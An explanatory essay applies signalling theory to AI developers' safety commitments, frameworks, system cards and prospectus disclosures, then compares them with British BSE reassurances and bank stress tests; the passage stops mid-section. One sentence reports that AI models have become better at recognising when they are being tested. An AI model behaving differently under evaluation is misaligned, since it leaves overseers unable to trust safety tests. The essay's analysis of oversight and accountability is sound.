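# AI developers' public safety commitments: when they are credible and what they tell us

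## What AI developers promise about safety, and who is listening

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. These companies, and the governments that deal with them, regularly tell the public how dangerous the systems are and what the companies will do about it. They mostly discuss large dangers, such as a system that might help somebody build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or act on its own in ways its makers cannot control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, found that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Much therefore depends on what the companies say and whether there is reason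 to believe them.

### Assurances, commitments and conditions

An assurance is a public statement that things are, or will stay, safe, while a commitment is a public statement of what the speaker will or will not do. On 3 December 2026 the White House issued a statement containing both, about an AI safety accord that six companies had signed in September. The commitment, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), was that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December. The assurance was the government's assessment, repeated by officials and companies, that recent discoveries by AI companies related to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

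The assurance is already true or false, but a listener without the technical details cannot tell which, and its wording does not rule out a slow or narrow threat. The commitment will be easier to judge, because it depends on whether the companies have an auditor on 1 January. The companies agreed to hire the auditor, but they made a weaker promise about board review, saying only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review their compliance.

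The promise of an auditor is unconditional and falls due on a set date. Many other safety promises are if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated safety measure if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability. OpenAI has published one of the plainest. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, meaning that it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, OpenAI will halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a matching standard.

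A promise can be worded as an if-then commitment yet commit a developer to very little. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in November 2026 that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a change of mind among the company's own leaders, with no test or threshold, so an outsider could never show that the company had passed the point at which it promised to stop.

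A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives a fuller example. The developer first names a "tripwire" capability, in this case the ability to coach a malicious person with a college education but no specialist background, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, until they have a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let a thief run the model without restrictions, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. Until it can do both, the developer must not release the model or even keep it.

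Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the dangerous capability next year can support the same promise as people who expect it never to arrive, since the sceptics expect the promise to require little more than running some tests. This also makes the promise easy to make early. Beyond the tests, the developer doesn't have to do anything until a model reaches the threshold, and the developer usually decides when that has happened.

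That decision is hard even for an honest developer. The direct experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, then compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can run it because success would mean a real weapon. Developers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology instead, which is easier for it than coaching a novice through the work. A poor score is therefore some evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score leaves it largely unclear whether the model has reached it. Some developers leave a buffer for this reason, applying the safeguards when a model seems to be getting close. They have acted on that principle at least sometimes. An update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards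 to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody create a biological weapon.

The Carnegie primer also allows for an escape clause, which lets a developer drop the commitment if a competitor that ignores it comes close to building more capable models. A promise with such a clause depends on the developer's own judgment of both the competition and the model.

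Other promises depend on rivals' actions from the start. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' conduct, recommends such promises for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them. Each developer would commit to act if assured that all the others will, and would explain how they could give that assurance. The site also asks developers to distinguish plans from binding commitments, since a company can abandon a plan without breaking its word. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus, the blogger thezvi found that the company would bring in embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access) on its own, but would slow its pace only if the whole industry did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* had objected that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge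 of this type, because some rival would always refuse. In November, however, Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks to the training of its next model.

### Where developers make these statements

In pledges to governments, several companies jointly make public commitments that a government has sought and that usually have no legal force. Governments arranged rounds of these pledges in 2023 and 2024. The White House accord of September 2026 is another example, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation. Britain followed in December with the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting between developers and King Charles III, as LaCasse reported in *UK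 secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

A company may sign many pledges, and one piece of work can count toward several of them. Anthropic's list of its pledges, *voluntary commitments*, includes its certification under an international standard for AI management under four of them. The number of pledges a developer has signed is therefore a poor guide to how much work it does.

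A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its strongest models for catastrophic risk and what it will do about the results. Most if-then commitments appear in these policies. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The frameworks generally cover the tests, the capability levels that call for action, security for the model weights, and responses ranging from restricted access to a halt in development. Some commitments are stricter than others. Meta commits to withholding a model it rates "High" and to stopping development of one it rates "Critical", while Amazon commits only to keeping a dangerous model from public release until it has appropriate safeguards. Developers can also revise their own policies, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

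Developers set out what they will do in frameworks and report what they did in system cards. A developer publishes a system card with a model, giving its safety tests and its judgement of the risk, so that outsiders can see the evidence behind the release. Anthropic's system cards run to hundreds of pages, but that does not show they are complete, as Amodei conceded in a September 2026 essay. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

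Executives write essays to argue a case to lawmakers, competitors, employees and the press at once. In one earlier in 2026, Amodei called for binding AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. In his November essay, of more than 4,000 words, he called for an industry slowdown, sketched legislation and announced the six-week delay.

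Legal filings give investors or regulators the information the law entitles them to. A company that wants to sell shares on Wall Street must disclose what might hurt the investment, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of such risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. Anthropic told investors there that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This is much more guarded than a system card that ends in a decision to release.

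There are two reasons to be careful about reading the filing as a confession. First, companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the length alone means little. Second, the disclosures are legally meant for shareholders. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company said little there about the risks to everybody else.

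### What outsiders cannot see

People outside a developer rely on these statements because they have little other information. The developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, how the model scored on internal tests and who argued against its release. Bengio and colleagues call this an information asymmetry. They grant that there are good reasons for some of the secrecy, since it protects intellectual property and can make a model harder to attack. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, and outsiders can't tell which kind they are seeing.

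An independent laboratory cannot build the same model to examine it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about three and a half times each year since 2020. Developers also use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell, so even a diligent customer cannot test their most capable systems.

Anthropic's delay shows how far this dependence goes, since nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see training begin in January. Tech Trenches makes this objection but accepts that the company probably did move something, because its prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Outsiders sometimes get access at a company's invitation. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff,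 and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Developers themselves do not know some of what outsiders want to know. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give the kind of robust, quantified guarantee against a particular harmful behaviour that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must give. An assurance can therefore be sincere and still be wrong, so a company's honesty is not enough to make its assurances reliable.

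### Three audiences

Of all the audiences for a company's safety commitments, its employees are best placed to check whether it keeps them. They may know what the tests found, whether safety teams got the staff and computing power they were promised, and whether a release date moved. The Carnegie Endowment noted that two companies' frameworks called for telling the board or the whole company about key decisions, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach. This is of limited use to the public if employees cannot safely speak about what they notice, so some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers who take their concerns to the authorities.

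The public, customers, investors and lawmakers mostly cannot make the comparison, so they have to judge a statement by its wording, the speaker's record, and what the speaker stands to lose. Their reactions are hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have seen caution as good business, but index funds also had to buy the stock because a major index provider was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close. No one can say how much of the rise the essay accounts for.

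Rivals and hostile states are the third audience, and a statement may deter or reassure them. Amodei estimated that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. When the gaps are that small, a promise to slow down matters to every competitor. A competitor might take it as permission to slow down too, or as a chance to overtake. It might also look for another motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that an earlier appeal from Anthropic for a slowdown came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion.

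A speaker cannot choose which of these groups hears a public statement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph from the November essay in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. That may reassure a customer, but a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal the weights also learns that the company thought its defences needed work.

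### Five questions to ask of any promise

Five questions help to establish how much a listener can take from a given statement.

1. What did the speaker promise? The exact words show whether it is an assurance or a commitment, whether it has a date or a condition, and who decides that the condition has arrived.
2. What would breaking it cost? The price might be a lawsuit, lost customers, the departure of staff or some embarrassment in the press. For many statements it is close to nothing.
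3. Who can check? A promise to hire an auditor leaves a public trace. A promise to guard the weights well does not, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, with the best record on measures such as watermarks in AI-generated content and the worst on the security of weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark, so part of that gap may lie in what the companies let anyone see.
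4. What happened? This includes whether the promise ever came due, since a developer that has never met its own condition has neither kept its word nor broken it.
5. Who changed their behaviour? Staff may resign or stay, a legislature may drop a bill, and a competitor may match the promise or ignore it. People who act on a statement at some expense to themselves give better evidence of how far they believed it than people who merely praise it.

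## When a promise carries information: the theory of signalling

All five questions help a listener judge how much more likely a developer is to make a statement when it is true than when it is false. Economists study this comparison in signalling theory, much of which grew out of work on job markets in the 1970s. In this theory, a signal is a statement or act from which others infer something they cannot observe directly. The sender's type is the hidden characteristic they want to learn, such as whether a developer is careful or careless.

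### How far a reassurance should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks a new model is safe with probability 0.80, and the developer then announces that it is safe. If the developer would have announced this whether or not it was true, the listener learns nothing from the announcement and should stay at 0.80, even though the announcement may well be true and the developer sincere.

Now suppose the developer gives the reassurance for 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 80 are safe, and the developer reassures the public about 76 of them and about 4 of the 20 unsafe ones. Of these 80 reassurances, 76 are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise the probability of safety to 0.95. The developer stays silent about the other 20 models, only 4 of which are safe, so silence should lower the probability to 0.20.

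Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, covers every case of this kind. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of safety after the message = odds of safety before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the model is safe, divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. A message with a ratio of one carries no information. For the reassurance, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises the odds that the model is safe from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. For silence, it is 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, which lowers the same odds to 1 to 4.

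The result depends most on how often the developer reassures the public about unsafe models. If it reassured the public about every safe model rather than 95 percent of them, a reassurance would raise the listener's belief to 0.952, hardly more than before. If it instead reassured the public about only 5 percent of unsafe models, the belief would reach 0.987. A listener therefore learns more from finding out what a developer does when its results are bad than from another reassurance about a good model.

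A developer also cannot, on average, raise the belief of a listener who knows its habits. In the example, the belief rises to 0.95 four times in five and falls to 0.20 one time in five, which averages to the original 0.80. No developer publishes the percentages that describe its habits, so the listener has to estimate them from what the developer stands to gain or lose by speaking.

### Pooling and separating

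*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how gains and losses can make a signal informative. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Spence assumes that the education teaches nothing useful.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A productive applicant can gain 1 by spending 0.75 on education, so they get it. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't. Education therefore identifies the productive applicants perfectly, although it did nothing to make them productive. An outcome like this is called separating, meaning that only one type finds it worthwhile to send the message, so the message reveals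 the type.

The example works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the education was. Spence also found that any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education separates the groups equally well. A sacrifice only has to be larger than the other type would make, so raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes productive applicants spend more without improving the sorting.

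The same market can settle into pooling, in which both types send the same message and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose half the applicants are of the more productive type. The employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is worth 1, and pays everybody else the average of 1.5. Even the less productive will spend 0.4 on education to earn 1.5 instead of 1, so everyone gets it and the employer cannot tell the two types apart. Spence concluded that a job requirement can last indefinitely while conveying no information.

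Published safety frameworks might work this way. A developer without a framework looks bad once most of its rivals have one, so even a careless developer has reason to write one. A listener can then learn little from a framework's existence and has to look for terms that a careless developer would have avoided.

A message can also lose its information over time. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes online freelance platforms that let workers state, for free, how many hours a week they could work. At first, workers who reported high availability got more invitations and signed more contracts. Eventually 88.6 percent of workers marked themselves as available for 30 or more hours a week, regardless of how busy they were. By then, those who claimed full-time availability were barely more likely than others to accept an invitation.

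### When talk costs nothing

The availability indicator had become cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice, cannot be checked and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want some of the same things. Crawford and Sobel published the classic model in 1982. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises it as showing that communication becomes less informative as the two sides' objectives diverge, until it conveys no information.

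For example, suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the exact figure. The developer would like the public to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. The public would not believe an exact figure, because the developer would understate it. But the developer can credibly report whether the risk is above or below 70. The public then estimates the risk at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above".

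A developer whose model has a risk of 60 would like the public to believe 50. That is closer to 35 than to 85, so the developer truthfully reports "below". A developer whose model has a risk of 80 would like the public to believe 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully reports "above". The public gets a coarse but honest warning. If the developer wanted to understate the risk by 25 points or more, no dividing line would make it report truthfully in every case, and the public should ignore its reports.

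The developer in this example tells the truth about severe risks because it would itself suffer if the public badly underestimated them. A company that would face lawsuits or closure after a disaster plausibly has this incentive, which is some reason to take a developer's alarming statements more seriously than its reassuring ones. But a developer may also gain from alarm if customers and investors take it as proof that the product is powerful, and in that case its warnings deserve as much skepticism as any other claim that benefits the speaker.

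Farrell and Rabin's 1996 survey *Cheap Talk* offers two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would have its own reasons to keep it. Suppose two developers would each rather delay a model than race, provided the other delays too. If one announces a delay and its rival believes it and delays, the announcer prefers to delay as well, so the promise is self-committing. But the announcer might benefit from the rival's delay whether or not it delayed itself. It would then want the rival to believe the announcement even if it were false, so the announcement would not be self-signalling. A cautious rival may therefore learn little from it, even though the announcer would have reason to keep its promise if believed.

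### Claims that a developer can prove

The analysis changes when the developer has evidence that it can show but cannot forge, such as a test result confirmed by an outside laboratory. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom showed why others then treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, again with every value equally likely, and can publish proof of its score for free.

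If the public assumed that silent developers had the average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish to show that it was better than that. Those still silent would then average 25, so developers above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing. A sceptical public can therefore assume that a silent developer has the worst score, which gives the others a reason to publish even if no law requires it.

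The reasoning requires the public to know that the developer has a score. Dye showed in 1985 that it fails if the developer might have no evidence, because the public then cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad score or has none. If half of all developers in the example never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't, those who score below about 41 stay silent, and the public treats every silent developer as if it had scored about 41. If 90 percent of developers have run the test, the cutoff falls to about 24.

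Requiring every developer to run a particular test can bring out information even if developers choose whether to publish the result, because they can no longer claim not to have one. Readers of a system card have to guess which unreported tests the company ran. If they knew the full list, they could treat each missing result as a bad one.

Developers may also stay silent because proof would reveal secrets they have good reason to keep. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without publishing the underlying evidence. When such an auditor is available, a developer has less excuse for silence, and listeners can again count that silence against it.

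### Four kinds of costly signal

A developer cannot show today what it will do next year, but it can make a promise more credible by sending a costly signal, a statement or act that makes the sender lose something either at once or if it breaks the promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways in which state leaders do this. They can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands with a public promise that loses them nothing when they make it but would harm them if they broke it. That harm is called an audience cost, the loss of reputation or support that follows from being seen to break one's word.

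*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands by separating when the sender pays from whether payment depends on its later conduct. The sender pays sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, but pays for tied hands only in the future and only if it breaks its word. It pays instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base, in the future whether or not it keeps its promise. It pays reducible costs immediately but recovers some or all of the money by doing what it promised. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters has paid in advance for part of a war, which makes its threat to fight one more believable.

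Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their example of tying hands is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. They count licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. They count continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, along with tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. One of their reducible costs is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can better understand, because the money may pay off later.

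Some of these examples are weaker signals than others. A public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands only if somebody would notice and punish a failure to test. A licence that the law requires of every developer burdens careful and careless developers alike, so holding one may not distinguish them. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may see costs differently from governments, so an official may misjudge what a company would lose by breaking a promise.

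The report's case study of language models, which Toner co-wrote while she sat on OpenAI's board, shows how a company's other actions can obscure a signal. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers received it well. The card did less to persuade a wider audience that the company put safety first, because the hugely popular release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal works only if its audience reads it as the sender intends. People who were watching AI companies begin to race had reason to read the card differently.

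Imbrie, Daniels and Toner contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. Waiting costs more than writing a document, but outsiders had to rely largely on the company's own account of its reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic both published a 244-page system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and offered that model only to selected partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

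Quek tested whether people respond to the four kinds of cost as the theory predicts. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a short scenario in which one country threatens war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 out of 10, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
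|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender gets its money back | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A threat that cost the sender a little did no better than a free one, except when the sender could recover the cost. Quek suggests, following Fearon, that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, since a determined sender would have paid more. If so, a developer would gain nothing from a token sacrifice.

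The ratings at cost 0 are a reason for some caution. A threat that costs nothing is the same threat in all four experiments, but its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, apparently because the description changed. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Participants also found costless threats more credible than a strict theory of cheap talk would predict, with 54 percent finding the threat credible in the sunk-cost experiment. The results suggest that wording can influence an audience even when the speaker has nothing at stake, but they don't show how regulators or investors interpret a company's statements, because the participants were members of the public reading about unnamed countries.

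### What breaking a promise has to cost

A public safety promise most resembles the signal called tying hands. A worked example shows how large the penalty for breaking such a promise has to be for the promise to carry information. Suppose being believed is worth 30 to a developer, in sales, goodwill or lighter regulation. Keeping the promise would cost a careless developer 100, but a careful one only 10, because it would have done most of the work anyway. Either developer would lose C by breaking the promise.

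- If C is below 10, both developers promise and both break their word, since breaking it is cheaper than keeping it even for the careful one.
- If C is between 10 and 30, both promise but only the careful developer keeps its word. The careless one pays C when it breaks the promise and still comes out ahead.
- If C is above 30, only the careful developer promises. The careless one would lose more than 30 by breaking the promise and 100 by keeping it.

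Above 30, but not below, the promise itself shows that the developer is careful. Between 10 and 30 the promise has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning that careful developers and others are equally likely to make it, so the listener can't tell which kind of developer made it until it falls due.

The example so far assumes that the audience believes every promise. A sceptical audience would allow for the careless developers. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and a promise earns 30 multiplied by the audience's estimate of the probability that the developer will keep it. If the penalty is below 10, a promise now earns nothing, because the audience knows that nobody would keep it. At a penalty of 12, every developer promises, the audience expects half of them to keep their word, and each promise earns 15. At a penalty of 20, only half of the careless developers still promise, so the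 audience expects developers to keep two promises in three. The last careless developers stop promising when the penalty reaches 30. Between 15 and 30, each increase in the penalty makes a promise more informative.

If developers can choose their own penalty, a careful developer loses nothing by choosing more than 30, since it doesn't expect to incur it. The logic is similar in Fearon's model, where leaders never bluff and do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs. Fearon found it puzzling that this logic does not seem to hold in all real cases. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) showed that bluffing becomes possible again when one act, such as mobilising an army, both sinks costs and ties hands.

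Real developers may have honest reasons to avoid heavy penalties. Brundage allows that a decisive signal may require a party to give up flexibility it is unwilling to lose. A careful company might fear that events outside its control would force it to break its word. A listener can still ask why a developer chose wording that exposed it to such small penalties, and whether a careful developer would need the kind of flexibility it kept.

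Conditional promises are harder to interpret. Suppose the same developers promise to act only if a model becomes dangerous, and everyone gives this a 10 percent chance. Keeping the promise would then cost the careless developer 100 only one time in ten, or 10 on average, while making it brings a certain gain of 30. The careless developer will therefore make the promise however high the penalty C is. If the model does become dangerous, the developer will break the promise if C is below 100 and keep it if C is above 100.

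A large enough penalty can make every developer keep this early promise, but no penalty can make the promise reveal which developers are careful. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. A listener who only wants the model contained may not care whether the developer is careful, if the penalty is high enough to make a careless one comply. A state can sometimes also take an action that makes it impossible to break its promise to another state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls this a foreclosure guarantee.

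### When the developer designs the test

A developer can also influence its audience without lying or breaking any promise, by choosing what evidence to produce. Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, a sender chooses a test before knowing its result and commits to reporting that result honestly. The listener knows exactly how the test works.

Suppose the same listener, who thinks a model is safe with probability 0.80, accepts a model only if that probability is at least 0.90. With no test, the listener refuses every model. With a perfect test, the listener accepts the 80 safe models in every 100. The developer can get more models accepted with a test that passes all the safe models and four ninths of the unsafe ones. About 89 models in 100 then pass, and 80 of them are safe, so the listener's probability that a passing model is safe is exactly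 0.90.

The test is informative because a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.80 to 0.90, and a failure proves that it is unsafe. But the listener is only just willing to accept a model at 0.90, so on average they do no better than if they refused every model, and all the benefit goes to the developer. If the listener required 0.98, the developer could let only about 8 percent of unsafe models pass.

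If an AI developer chooses the questions, the pass mark and how hard testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, it has considerable freedom to design a test that some unsafe models will pass. It can do this without knowing which models those are. An accurate report of a pass is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe. A listener can reduce the risk of being misled by having somebody else set the pass mark, or by asking what share of unsafe models the test would catch.

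*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a paper on how far people should trust the output of AI systems, ranks Bayesian persuasion as most trustworthy, then verifiable disclosure, then cheap talk. This order reasonably reflects how tightly each form binds the sender, but a developer that strictly follows the rules of Bayesian persuasion can still pass 44 percent of unsafe models.

Without the binding, a pass is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the developer can secretly repeat a failed test once, and an unsafe model's second result is independent of its first. About 69 percent of unsafe models would then pass at least once. A listener who knew this would put the probability that a passing model is safe at only 0.85, and would refuse the model. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds the same weakness in a setting where a defender spends money to deter a challenger.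 In one of its schemes, a high-type defender must pay for the signal and a low-type defender must send none. Unless the defender commits to the scheme in advance, the low type profits by paying for the signal too.

### Costs, reputations and honest mistakes

In these models, listeners know how much each type loses by sending a signal, which is hard to establish for a real company that, for example, delays a release. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that developers recoup much of the enormous cost of training a leading model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. The loss is real, but it distinguishes a careful developer only if a careless one would have refused to bear it. A company that was going to be late anyway, or that lacked the computing power to serve more customers, gives up much less than the public supposes.

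New technology can also make it easier for weaker senders to imitate stronger ones. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investment after the arrival of AI writing tools, a signal is credible to the extent that producing it takes more knowledge and effort for some senders than for others. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who use such tools and finds that easier imitation raises the standard an able applicant has to reach to stand out. If that standard becomes too hard to reach, able and less able applicants may submit the same thing. Applicants in the model can also offer evidence that AI is less able to produce for them, such as a supervised work trial. By analogy, a long and polished safety document is becoming weaker evidence of care than an inspection that the developer does not control.

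Reputation can make a promise credible even when making it has no immediate cost. Spence left reputation out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one, but he noted that more prominent senders may find it worthwhile to do so. AI developers make statements every few months to much the same audience, and *The Confidence Game* cites work showing that a sender may communicate more honestly over repeated dealings to build credibility.

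This works only if the audience sees the breaches. In the tying-hands example, if outsiders discover one broken promise in four, the penalty on discovery has to exceed 120 to deter a careless developer as well as a guaranteed penalty of 30 would. The chance of discovery may be even lower for a promise about the security of model weights. A good record is also weaker evidence if the promises were easy to keep, since even a careless developer would keep them.

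Finally, the sender may not know the facts. Suppose an honest developer runs a test that passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and reassures the public whenever a model passes. These percentages are the same as in the first example, so a reassurance again raises the listener's belief only to 0.95. Raising it further requires a better test. A heavier penalty for lying would not help, because the developer isn't lying.

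Dishonesty makes a reassurance even less reliable than test errors alone do. If the developer also gave the reassurance after half of its failed tests, a listener's confidence should rise only to 0.87. Senders also have a reason to overstate what they know, because they want to appear well informed. *The Confidence Game* notes that this wish can itself hamper communication. A developer that admits its tests cannot settle the question may look less competent than a rival that ran the same tests and claims they can.

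## Official reassurance in other fields: British beef, bank stress tests and the European Central Bank

British officials in the 1990s had to choose between sounding sure and admitting what they did not know about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Vets had first identified this fatal brain disease in British cattle in 1986, and nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. For years, ministers and their medical advisers said that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, they had to announce that people had probably caught BSE.

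### British beef, 1990 to 1996

The government had taken one important precaution in late 1989 by banning the parts of the cow most likely to carry infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The Independent reported that the agriculture ministry pushed the ban through on its own while the health department worried about scaring the public.

In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE could spread to other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said that beef was safe to eat. According to the official inquiry, as quoted in The Telegraph, Acheson did not explain that he considered it safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the dangerous parts.

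The public therefore heard an unconditional assurance, although it held only if slaughterhouses did their job. In 1995 government vets found spinal cord still attached to some carcasses. That December the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, nevertheless said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", a statement he later called a mistake, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

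On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. Within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new variant eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

An inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 after two and a half years. It concluded that the government had not lied, because officials sincerely thought the risk to people was remote. The Independent quotes its finding that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", even though many could see the risk. Officials also feared an "irrational" public response that would destroy the beef industry.

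The inquiry still judged the "campaign of reassurance" a mistake, and the government repeated the inquiry's passage on this in its statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2000). The public felt betrayed in March 1996, and confidence in what the government said about risk became "a further casualty of BSE". In the same passage, the inquiry accepted that scientists linked the human cases to BSE as early as they reasonably could. Ministers could still have said years earlier that they did not know whether there was a link.

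Officials' view of the risk changed over those years, but Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* describes how they kept saying that beef was safe, sometimes without qualification, and did not tell the public that their view had changed. One witness called this "leaning into the wind" of alarmist press coverage. Officials gave the same assurance whether the evidence was comforting or worrying, so the assurance had a likelihood ratio close to one. The public could not check it, because the human disease takes years to appear.

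The reassurance may also have made beef more dangerous. New precautions looked like concessions to public anxiety, so the people who had to enforce them could think they were unnecessary. A slaughterhouse worker who heard that beef carried no conceivable risk had less reason to be careful when removing a spinal cord.

### Two bank stress tests

Bank supervisors normally avoid this problem by keeping the results of their examinations confidential. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, broke with that practice during the financial crisis in 2009, when investors did not know which large banks would survive. With other supervisors, it ran a stress test, which estimates how much each bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether its capital could absorb the losses. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that takes losses before depositors do. European supervisors ran and published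 a similar test in July 2010 through the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS).

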